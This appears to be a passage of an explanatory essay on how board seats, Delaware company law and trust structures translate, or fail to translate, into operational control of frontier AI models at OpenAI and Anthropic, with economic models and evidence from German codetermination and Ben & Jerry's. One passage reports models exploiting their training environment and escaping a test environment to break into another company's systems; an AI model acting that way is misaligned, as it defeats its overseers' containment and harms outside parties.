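# Board seats and operational control of frontier AI systems

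## How a company's decisions reach its AI models

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software through which it acts. A few companies build such systems, and like other companies they have shareholders, a board of directors and a chief executive. Many proposals for making the technology safer rely on the board, on the reasoning that if enough directors answer to the public interest, the company will hold back a dangerous model even when releasing it would be profitable. But a board seat is a legal right, while the people who train, release and host a model determine what it does in practice. This raises the question of how much control a board seat gives over the model.

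Most of the evidence comes from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the for-profit company that builds the models. The nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's shares began trading on a stock exchange on 19 November 2026.

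### Shareholders, directors, officers and trustees

Both companies are subject to Delaware law. *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* of the Delaware Code puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, unless the charter provides otherwise. Because direction is enough, a board need not run the business itself, and in a large company it does not.

Shareholders have less direct control. They elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, and some major transactions need their consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, explains that shareholders have no right to run the business from day to day. A shareholder with 60% of the votes could not order an engineer to withdraw a model. She would have to replace directors until the board agreed to withdraw it,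 and the board would then have to instruct the chief executive.

A single director has little power to command the company. Under the default rules, a majority of the board makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of those four can bind the company, but one director acting alone cannot, however alarmed. A charter can change these rules. It can let one class of shares elect its own directors, whom only that class may then remove without cause, and it can give some directors more votes than others. The Trust's seats at Anthropic depend on a provision for class elections, since the Trust holds the Class T share, which elects directors.

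Anthropic's trustees are one step further from its models than its directors are. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. According to the same text, the board selects and oversees the company's leaders, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else.

A board acts mainly by appointing and dismissing managers and by approving or refusing their plans, because outside directors meet only at intervals, usually have other work, and know about a model mostly what officers and employees tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on such reports. A board has few options between refusing a plan and replacing the managers, and dismissal is a poor way to settle a disagreement over one release with a chief executive whom the board otherwise wants to keep.

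### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

Few people can enforce the duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the members of the public whose interests they must weigh. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company,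 shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For an AI developer worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, so listing cuts the required holding by a factor of 5,000. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

Delaware's judges first tested these duties in July 2026, in a shareholder suit over the sale of a PBC, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). The Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether the *Revlon* rule applied, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price. The court concluded that the rule does not set the standard of conduct for PBC directors. It did not decide how closely judges should examine such a sale, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded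 enough to overcome the statutory safe harbour. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) summarises the directors' task as balancing interests rather than simply getting the most for shareholders.

A PBC board would be well protected legally if it withheld a lucrative model on safety grounds, and about as well protected if it released a risky one, provided the directors were informed and disinterested. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. It added the Trust for that reason.

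### Three meanings of "control"

Arguments about who controls an AI company often run together three separate powers.

One form of control over a frontier AI company is the power to choose who leads it. Shareholders, trustees and directors hold this power by law, and outsiders can usually tell when someone has used it. A second is the power to decide on a particular training run or release. A board may claim this power because it directs the whole business, but in practice it leaves most such decisions to managers. A third is the power to determine what a running model does, which nobody exercises by passing a resolution. A model's behaviour results from its training, the instructions and filters that engineers put around it, the tools it can use and its users' requests, and sometimes it does things that neither its developers nor its users intended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,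 published in May 2026, lists "loss of control" among the risks the company has to manage, and uses the term for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Different people can hold these powers. Trustees who elect most of a board may never see a release decision, and a chief executive who approves a release may poorly understand how the model will behave with a million users. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, whoever holds that right. Operational control is the practical ability to train, change, release, restrict or shut down a model.

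### One order, followed down the chain

A board might decide that a finished model is too dangerous and order the company not to release it. This is about the easiest order to carry out, because employees can comply by doing nothing, whereas an order to make a model more honest would require skilled work from hundreds of them. Even so, the order has to pass through several people, and OpenAI has published enough about its procedures to show who they are.

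The first difficulty is identifying the responsible board, because OpenAI has more than one that oversees safety. Its Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee under Zico Kolter in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Quartz reported at the time that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models and that, together with the full board, it could delay a release. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board, while the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the same risks for the purposes of European law. A board resolution forbidding a model's release also needs to define "release". If the directors don't specify whether the term covers use by the company's own staff, a trial with twenty chosen customers, or a smaller model trained on the forbidden model's outputs, someone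 lower in the company will decide.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) gives the chief executive or a delegate all final decisions on deployment, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. The board's committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or mandate another course. Managers therefore normally decide first, and directors may reverse the decision if they learn of it in time. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes a stronger right, dating from OpenAI's later restructuring, under which the committee "supposedly" has an effective power of approval and can halt releases. A power of approval makes managers come to the board before they act, rather than leaving the board to respond afterwards.

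A chief executive who disliked the order could ask the board to reconsider, commission more tests, or read "release" narrowly and give selected partners access to the model. The board would have grounds to dismiss a chief executive who disobeyed outright, but probably not one who read the order narrowly. The directors might also learn of the narrow reading only from the chief executive.

OpenAI's internal release committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and proposed safeguards and then recommends what to do. It has no veto. Company leaders appoint its members and chair for limited terms, and they can decide without it; under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group cannot "filibuster". Its influence comes from making the final decision on whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. If a model falls outside it, the reports that a director would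 ask to see may never be written. The group's reasons are recorded, and employees can request a summary.

Managers also shape the teams that do the testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported the disbanding of the company's preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Whoever is right, management's ordinary powers include this kind of reorganisation, which can change what reaches the board without changing the board's rights.

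Some of this may be out of date, because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage, from research through internal use to external release, with the Foundation board's safety committee overseeing the decisions.

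Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, logs access and requires several people to approve it, so no single engineer should be able to publish or copy them. Anthropic set out similar plans in 2024. In May 2025, however, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as determined and skilled employees, from the threats that its security standard for more dangerous models had to protect against, according to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

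Ordinary slippage is more likely than sabotage, and Anthropic has published some examples of its own. In 2024, its review of the first year of its safety policy found that staff had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy although one reading of the text required an amendment first, and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. The company judged the risk minimal, and that may well be right. But these lapses show how delay and reinterpretation can happen through small, defensible choices by people who have no wish to defy anyone. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for staff to report noncompliance anonymously to a designated officer, which gives leadership one more way to learn of such choices.

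Engineers can also stop activities that no director has heard about. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system under which teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. That is too little time to convene a board. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model in research use stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026) notes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it serves to customers. The claims about speed and reliability are OpenAI's own.

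Much of the hardware used to train and run AI models belongs to compute suppliers, companies that provide chips or data centres. According to an OpenAI job notice, capacity from the largest cloud companies, operators that rent out space for servers, and other third parties directly serves its models. A supplier has nothing to do when the order is not to release a model, but it may matter a good deal when the order is to withdraw one already on sale, especially if it sells access to the model under its own contract. Directors would see that contract if managers brought it to them, but they would have to trust that every copy of the model had been removed.

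A company runs its AI models before releasing them, in training, in tests and often in its own staff's work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. A board resolution against release would not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. Not For Private Gain dates the start of the problem two months earlier, when models in training discovered how to exploit their training environment. What a director could have known at that point depended on whether staff recognised the signs and reported them to their superiors.

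### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory and company law identify who holds formal authority and predict when it will turn into real authority, but they don't show what any company actually did. Studies of board seats in other industries do measure outcomes, across many companies and with proper comparison groups. Their evidence is indirect, however, because none of those companies was training a frontier model.

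The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 is much more relevant because it tested a board's power to dismiss its chief executive. But it is only one case, and its participants still disagree about parts of it. Governing documents state rights exactly but give little information about how they are used. They also date quickly. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 changed the facts about the Trust, so earlier descriptions are now outdated, including *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 account by its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

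The record of releases, restrictions and pauses in 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence of operational control, but the companies wrote most of it, and "we decided" doesn't identify who made the decision. The record also understates quiet influence. If managers drop a plan because they expect the board to refuse it, no vote takes place, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the board's veto had any effect. Exit threats, which are credible threats by staff, investors or suppliers to leave or to withhold what the company needs, can be missed in the same way. The most effective ones may never become public, because the company gives way first.

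## What economic theory and company law predict about formal authority

Directors may have the right to refuse a release but still depend on managers for nearly everything they know about the AI model. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when such a right changes a decision. In their mathematical model, a principal can keep or delegate the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. Their first example is a board and its management.

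### What the right to decide is worth

The board and the managers can carry out one of several projects, or none. At an AI developer, the projects might include releasing a model now, releasing it with heavier restrictions, or keeping it for internal use. At first the projects all look alike. The board investigates and learns which project is best for it with probability E; otherwise it learns nothing. Managers investigate too, and succeed with probability e. The board gains B from its best project. Managers have their own favourite, which is also the board's best project with probability a. In the simplest version of the model, the board gains nothing from the managers' favourite when it isn't also the board's best.

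Some options are so bad that an uninformed board would not pick one at random. It accepts the managers' recommendation instead, because that is worth aB on average and doing nothing is worth zero. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The managers then have real authority, even though the board could lawfully overrule them.

A board with the right to decide can expect this much, before the cost of its own effort:

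EB + (1 − E)eaB

The first part covers the cases in which the board knows its best option and chooses it. The second covers those in which only the managers know anything and the board approves their favourite. If the managers hold the right instead, they choose their favourite whenever they know which it is, and take the board's suggestion only when they don't. The board then expects:

eaB + (1 − e)EB

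Multiplying out the brackets and subtracting the second sum from the first leaves:

Ee(1 − a)B

As long as E and e stay fixed, the right to decide is worth Ee(1 − a)B to the board. Ee is the probability that the board and the managers both know their own best option, 1 − a is the probability that they want different things, and B is what the board loses if the managers get their way. The right is worth nothing to the board if it never knows its own best option or never disagrees with the managers.

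Suppose B is 100, a is 0.6 and e is 0.9, so managers share the board's preference six times in ten and usually know what they are doing.

| Board's chance of knowing its best option (E) | Expected gain with the right | Expected gain without it | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 95.4 | 63.0 | 32.4 |

Because B is 100, the last column also gives the percentage of decisions that change because the board has formal authority. A board that knows its best option 10% of the time changes 3.6% of decisions, although it could lawfully change any of them.

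Knowledge is worth more to a board that can act on it. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 18.4 to the expected gain of a board with the right to decide, but only 4 to that of a board without it. Directors who can only advise therefore have less reason to study.

A board can also gain by choosing its managers well. If E stays at 0.1 and a rises from 0.6 to 0.9, perhaps because the board appoints a chief executive who shares its aims, the expected gain rises from 58.6 to 82.9. That is more than the 77 the board would get by becoming five times as well informed. The right to overrule is then worth only 0.9, because the board would seldom want to use it. But directors who know little about the company's work may also find it hard to tell whether a candidate shares their aims.

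### Refusing without knowing

In these figures, a disagreement loses the board only the gain it hoped for, but a dangerous model could do much more harm. Aghion and Tirole mostly leave this case out, but it is easy to add. If the board loses L whenever the managers' favourite is not the board's best option, approving the favourite blindly is worth aB − (1 − a)L, which is 60 − 0.4L in the example. Once L exceeds 150, this is negative, and even a board that knows nothing does better to refuse. With L at 300, the board loses 60 on average from each blind approval. If managers decide alone and find their favourite nine times in ten, the board loses 54 on average, so the right to refuse is worth 54 even to a board with no knowledge.

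But such a board also turns down the six in ten recommendations that it would have wanted. Aghion and Tirole suggest a partial solution in a footnote: the board can withhold approval until the managers disclose information that rules out the harmful option. This works only with what they call hard information, which the board can easily verify once it has seen it. If directors cannot check a safety test themselves or have someone independent check it, they still have to take the managers' word. The solution therefore offers little help to a committee that can demand briefings but cannot check them.

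### How managers respond

People investigate harder when they expect to use what they find, so E and e will not stay fixed. Suppose the managers' favourite is worth 10 to them, and the board's choice is worth 6 to them on average. While the board has the final say, the managers benefit from their own research only if the board has learned nothing. At E = 0.5, finding their favourite is therefore worth 5 to them. If they had the final say, it would be worth 7, because they would get 10 for certain instead of a 50% chance of 6. A board that gives up the final say encourages its managers to investigate, and may be better off as a result.

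Whether it does depends a good deal on how much it knew to begin with. At E = 0.1, the board breaks even if e rises from 0.9 to 0.972. But managers hardly notice interference from so ignorant a board, and finding their favourite is worth 9 to them with the board in charge and 9.4 without it. If e rose in the same proportion, to 0.94, the board would expect 57, slightly less than the 58.6 it had before. At E = 0.5 no amount of extra initiative is enough, since even managers who always found their favourite would leave the board with 60 instead of 77. (The board would also study less after giving up the right, which makes delegation look a little worse still.)

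Delegation benefits a board when managers are strongly motivated by independence and want roughly what the board wants. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals are more likely to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them, matter a lot to the agent, and are too new for the principal to know well. Releasing a frontier model is new enough to favour delegation, but far too important for a safety-minded board to delegate comfortably.

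Authority also affects what managers tell the board. In the example, a manager gets 6 on average if the board knows its best option, and 9 if it doesn't (a 0.9 chance of getting 10). Managers would therefore rather withhold information that would make the board's own inquiry easier. If they had the final say, they would lose nothing by sharing it and might get a useful suggestion back. So when aims differ sharply, a board with a veto may learn less from managers than a board without one. Reporting duties and outside tests can offset this, provided managers don't control what goes into them.

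Time pressure makes rubber-stamping more likely. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where a product soon becomes obsolete, each day of study costs the board a day of profit, so a board with less time investigates less thoroughly. They add that managers whose preferred project differs from the board's might deliberately delay the proposal, although the delay may make directors suspicious. A board that supervises many activities has a similar problem because it has less attention for each. When several owners or overseers share the benefit of monitoring management, each may leave the monitoring to the others.

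Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, managers decide on deployment and the board may reverse their decisions, which corresponds to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Suppose that reversing a launch costs 60 in refunds, broken contracts and embarrassment. The board would then reverse a launch if doing so gained it 160 before that cost, but not if it gained only 40. If managers needed the board's consent before launching, the board could block the launch in either case, because it would avoid the cost of reversal. It therefore matters a good deal whether OpenAI's safety committee now has the power to approve launches or only to review them.

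### Ownership, access and exit

No charter can list every decision that a new technology will raise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print one. The publisher can offer to pay for it, but the printer can refuse and will use that power to charge more.

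In a corporation, Grossman and Hart write, the shareholders as a group have control and delegate it to the board. The board therefore makes the final decision about assets the company owns, such as its model weights, on matters that the charter and the company's contracts don't cover. If the company rents its chips, the supplier keeps every right over them that it has not signed away. Because these residual rights cover situations that nobody could describe in advance, an owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only when intervention is wise, and managers who fear interference may put less effort into their work.

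Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from it. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board, and the skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, expects 120, and learns. People put their effort into satisfying whoever will control their access to what they need for their work.

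An AI developer's assets include the weights, the code and the computing clusters. The company owns or rents them, and the board has the legal power to decide who uses them. But researchers have reason to please the chief executive if they expect that person to decide their access and their projects for years to come. Hart and Moore point out that an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer of an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A board that dismisses a chief executive relies on being able to keep the other staff, and loses this advantage if they leave too.

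*The Firm as a Subeconomy* objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. This gap matters here because the company owns the weights, rather than any director or trustee. Directors can lock someone out only if an officer or engineer changes the permissions.

*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) proposes that companies give people power largely by regulating their access to critical resources. It argues that access can motivate employees better than ownership because they gain power from access only by making the right investment, such as learning to work with the resource. An engineer who has spent two years on a training system that few others understand has this kind of power without owning any shares.

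In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales describe how institutional investors tried to discipline the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi by cutting the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and took many key executives and some important clients with him. Colleagues and clients had adapted to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. On their view, the directors had made their mistake years earlier, by only appointing and paying top managers. They should also have taken an interest in who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that more of these relationships tied people to the firm. The equivalent for an AI developer's board would be to know which few people can carry out a large training run, and to make sure that they don't all depend on one executive.

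Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* summarises a 1970 book in which the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Easy exit can make people less inclined to complain, but a believable threat to leave gives a complaint more force. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes his observation that the best-informed shareholders of a badly run company tend to sell their shares, and so do little to improve it. Trustees with no financial stake have no shares to sell. Unless they resign, they have only voice and their votes, while the managers and researchers they oversee can take their skills elsewhere.

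### When a threat to dismiss is credible

A board's power to dismiss the chief executive influences decisions only if the chief executive believes that the board would use it. Let G be what the board would gain from a successful dismissal, p the probability that the dismissal succeeds, and C the cost of attempting it, in departures, lost investment and delay. Aghion and Tirole's principal overrules an agent only when the stakes exceed the cost of doing so. Applied to dismissal, the same reasoning makes the threat credible if:

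pG > C

Suppose that G is 50 and C is 20. If the dismissal has an 80% chance of succeeding, the board expects to gain 40, which is more than C, so the threat is credible. If the chance is 30%, the board expects to gain only 15 and would be unwise to try. The threat stops being credible once the chance falls below 40%.

Employees can lower p and raise C by threatening to leave with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did by letter in November 2023. The threat makes a dismissal less likely to last and more damaging to attempt. In the example, if their departure would raise C to 60, the board should not act even if it were certain to succeed. Directors can raise p or lower C, for instance by having a successor ready, explaining their reasons to staff, or avoiding reliance on a single investor who is loyal to the chief executive.

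A threat of dismissal is most believable in the gravest disputes. If the directors believe that a planned release could be disastrous, G, the gain from a successful dismissal, might be 500, and even a 30% chance of success would justify a loss of 60. The threat is much weaker against a series of small steps, none of which would justify a crisis by itself, though the board can count future obedience as part of G if it expects later executives to remember the dismissal.

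A credible threat of dismissal deters a chief executive only if they would lose more by defying the board than by obeying it. Suppose a chief executive would lose 10 by obeying, in revenue or ambition, and 30 by being dismissed. If the probability p that the board dismisses them for defiance is 0.8, the expected loss from defiance is 24, so obedience is the better choice. But if a rival would offer the chief executive a similar post with the same colleagues, they might lose only 5 by being dismissed. The expected loss from defiance is then 4, and the chief executive can ignore the board even though its threat is credible.

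### The board's powers and duties in Delaware law

Delaware law gives directors strong formal authority. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, cites *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) for the "cardinal precept" that directors, rather than stockholders, manage a corporation. The precept rests on section 141(a) of the state's corporation law.

The Delaware Code lets a board delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of directors. The board's resolution or the bylaws could therefore give a safety committee full authority to refuse a release, though the committee could not change the bylaws. Directors can meet by telephone at short notice. To act without a meeting, they all have to consent in writing or electronically, so one director who is unreachable or opposed can prevent this. The code leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board, so outsiders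 would need to read the bylaws to know who can appoint the chief executive.

Founders and investors sometimes obtain power over a board by contract. In a case about the investment bank Moelis, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that section 141(a) prevails over conflicting market practice. In a similar case, the Delaware courts found that a founder could not use a governance agreement to require his advance approval for a range of major transactions, though such a term might well be valid in a commercial agreement. The state legislature amended the law in 2024 to permit many such contracts, so founders and investors can now agree to more than these rulings allowed. Determining who controls a board therefore still requires reading the company's side agreements as well as its charter.

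Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty roughly means putting the company's interests before their own, and care means informing themselves properly before they decide. According to the State of Delaware, courts defer to the business judgment of directors who meet both duties, so judges will not ordinarily ask whether delaying a model was a good business decision.

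The law on public benefit corporations also protects directors. Under the Delaware Code, a director who strikes the wrong balance between profit and public benefit has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for that reason alone, provided the director has no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise. Bad faith and disloyalty are the failings for which a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages, so a director who gets the balance wrong faces little personal risk. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict over the balance, unless it would also create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large holding can therefore vote on whether to delay a profitable release.

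Shareholders can take the matter to court only if their combined holding is large enough and they own the shares on the day the suit begins. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is always enough, so a modest group of investors could qualify, but they would then face the protections just described. Because the statute counts shares regardless of their power to elect directors, a trust could appoint most of a board and still hold too little stock to sue it.

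The required report to shareholders is also a weak check, because the board chooses its own objectives for the public benefit and its own standards for measuring progress. The report must state both, along with the facts about that progress and an assessment of it.

### Predictions to test against the record

If Aghion and Tirole are right, directors will change decisions mainly where they have their own sources of information and enough time to use them. A board that can commission its own tests should therefore change more decisions than a board with the same powers that relies on management's summaries. Evidence that poorly informed boards regularly overrule their managers would count against the theory, unless the directors refused on principle because they feared a disaster. As Aghion and Tirole recognise, counting refusals will miss the plans that managers never put forward.

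Boards should also find it easier to withhold consent than to reverse a decision already in effect. Where managers are allowed to launch first and report later, reversals should be rare and limited to serious cases, and should become rarer as competition speeds up releases.

A board's attempt to dismiss an executive should succeed where staff and investors stay, and fail where they can follow the executive to a well-funded employer. The strength of the board's legal right to dismiss should make little difference. If a board kept control even though most of the company's staff were ready to leave, that would be strong evidence against this view.

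The duty to balance profit against public benefit is likely to produce few lawsuits over safety. Shareholders are likely to bring any lawsuits over the duty, and most will probably concern money, as in *Drakes Landing*. The duty may still influence directors who take it seriously, but court records would not show that influence.

These theories simplify in ways that matter for AI. Aghion and Tirole treat the board as one person with one set of aims, although real directors disagree and may side with management. Aghion and Tirole also leave chains of authority with several layers to later research, and Anthropic's chain runs from trustees to directors to managers to staff. They assume that anyone who investigates a project either learns the truth or knows that they have learned nothing. With a new AI model, the board and the managers may both be confident and wrong. The theory also assumes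 that a project goes ahead as chosen, but engineers may misread an instruction and an AI model may behave in ways that nobody chose.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, managers draw a fixed wage and do not respond to financial incentives. When Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption, a share of the profit aligns managers' interests more closely with those of a board that wants profit, which increases the managers' real authority. But large stockholdings may put executives more at odds with a board whose purpose is to forgo profit when safety requires it. Some researchers join frontier AI companies because they worry about the technology, and they might back a cautious board even at considerable personal sacrifice. Neither the bargaining models nor the statute provides a way to predict how many would.

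## What board seats for outsiders have achieved in other companies

A change in German law assigned directors to ordinary companies in a way that was close to random, which researchers cannot do with AI developers. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses this change to measure what happens when workers' representatives hold a third of a board's seats.

### Workers on German boards

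A German stock corporation has an executive board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints, pays and can dismiss the executives. The supervisory board often has to approve large investments too. From 1952 nearly every stock corporation had to give at least a third of its supervisory seats to people elected by the workforce. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, while the opposition wanted to keep it. Under their compromise, existing companies kept the worker seats permanently, but those that registered on or after 10 August 1994 had none unless they grew past 500 employees.

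Companies that registered shortly before that date should resemble those that registered shortly after it, so any later difference between them probably comes from the seats. Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations that registered within two years of that date. To account for general trends, they also tracked about 12,600 limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. Founders had little time to time their registration, because politicians reached their compromise only weeks before the law passed, and registrations did not bunch on either side of the date. The law did change the boards. Among small listed companies, workers held 29% of the seats in those registered before the date and about 3% in those registered after it.

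Giving workers board seats had no measurable effect on pay. In the simplest comparisons, average wages in companies with worker seats ranged from 1.2% lower to 2.5% higher than in companies without them, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences in the workers each company employed, Jäger and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Pay was also no more equal within companies that had worker seats.

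Holding a third of the board seats did not give workers a detectably larger share of what their company produced. Among companies without worker seats, those with 10% more output per worker paid their workers about 0.7% more. Among companies with worker seats, the figure was about 0.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The seats did not discourage investment either. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had warned in 1979 that workers with this kind of power would consume the company's assets, and that investors would stop providing capital. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker seats had more fixed assets per worker. Their central estimates imply 55% to 80% more, but the margins of error are wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. They found no effect on profits, but had no data on dividends.

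The seats may have changed so little because, as Jäger and colleagues point out, the owners' representatives always keep a majority. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a minority might have real authority over matters the owners care little about, but wages are unlikely to be one of them. Supervisory boards also don't set wages directly, and worker directors, like all directors, owe their legal duty to the company. Most supervisory board votes are reportedly unanimous, so worker directors could have influenced decisions before the vote. But if they had used that influence to raise pay much, it would have shown up in the wage data.

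In a wider review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reached similar conclusions about codetermination, or workers' participation in running a company. They found zero or small positive effects on workers and companies, though the evidence leaves room for moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. They also compared countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy as a whole or on the quality of industrial relations. They suggest that the laws give workers little authority, that workers in these countries already had a good deal of informal influence, and that unions and collective bargaining may affect what the laws achieve. The point about informal influence may not apply to AI developers, since members of the public start with almost none.

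Giving workers half the board seats may achieve more than giving them a third. In 1951 a German law gave workers equal representation on the boards of large coal, mining and steel companies, and the economist Jan Svejnar later estimated that this raised wages in those industries by 6%. He had to compare whole industries, though, and steel wages could have risen for other reasons. A 1976 law gave workers half the seats in other companies with more than 2,000 employees but let a chair, usually from the shareholders' side, break ties. Researchers found only small effects on labour costs.

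German manufacturers are very different from AI developers. Few of the companies in the main study had more than 500 employees, and average wages are a poor measure of what a safety director achieves, since one might justify a whole career by stopping a single release. But most worker directors were employees who already knew the company. An outsider who joins an AI developer's board will usually know less about the business, and will want to influence decisions that matter at least as much to the owners as wages do.

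### Companies that foundations own

Some foundations control companies outright. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors found that these foundations keep their shares longer than other owners do. The companies they own replace managers less often, borrow less, and seem to perform about as well financially as other companies.

These comparisons have no equivalent of the German cut-off date. Founders are more likely to hand a company to a foundation if it is already profitable and stable, so some of the stability that researchers find may predate the foundation's control. Companies that later fail or are sold also drop out of the count. The studies are good evidence that foundation control can last and need not ruin a business, but weaker evidence that it would make a different company more stable.

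Examples from other companies also provide little evidence of what happens when a mission conflicts with profit. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter looked at two well-known cases in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, but its trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to a school, so they want Hershey to be profitable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's directors, and its first stated objective is to give the company's business and research a stable basis. Other investors can accept both aims. Bodies with a mission also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors to object.

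Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed people who can override them for a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep a board it could not control. Nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority vote among themselves. Unilever filled the other two seats, one of them with the chief executive.

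The independent directors controlled the board, but Unilever kept control of everything the sale agreements did not assign to the board, including finance and operations. The agreements gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and let it direct charitable giving. The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors, and could direct every employee through the chief executive.

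For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors later said in a court complaint that they had stopped the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 by objecting that it would conflict with the social mission. If that is accurate, it is a good example of influence that the public rarely sees.

The public conflict was over sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. A local licensee, Avi Zinger, made and sold the ice cream, and he kept selling it in the territories, apparently because Israeli law forbade him to refuse customers by location. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

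The directors did not control the wording of the announcement. They wanted a statement that did not mention continued sales in Israel. The chief executive had a sentence added to the company's website promising that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors could only send their own statement to NBC.

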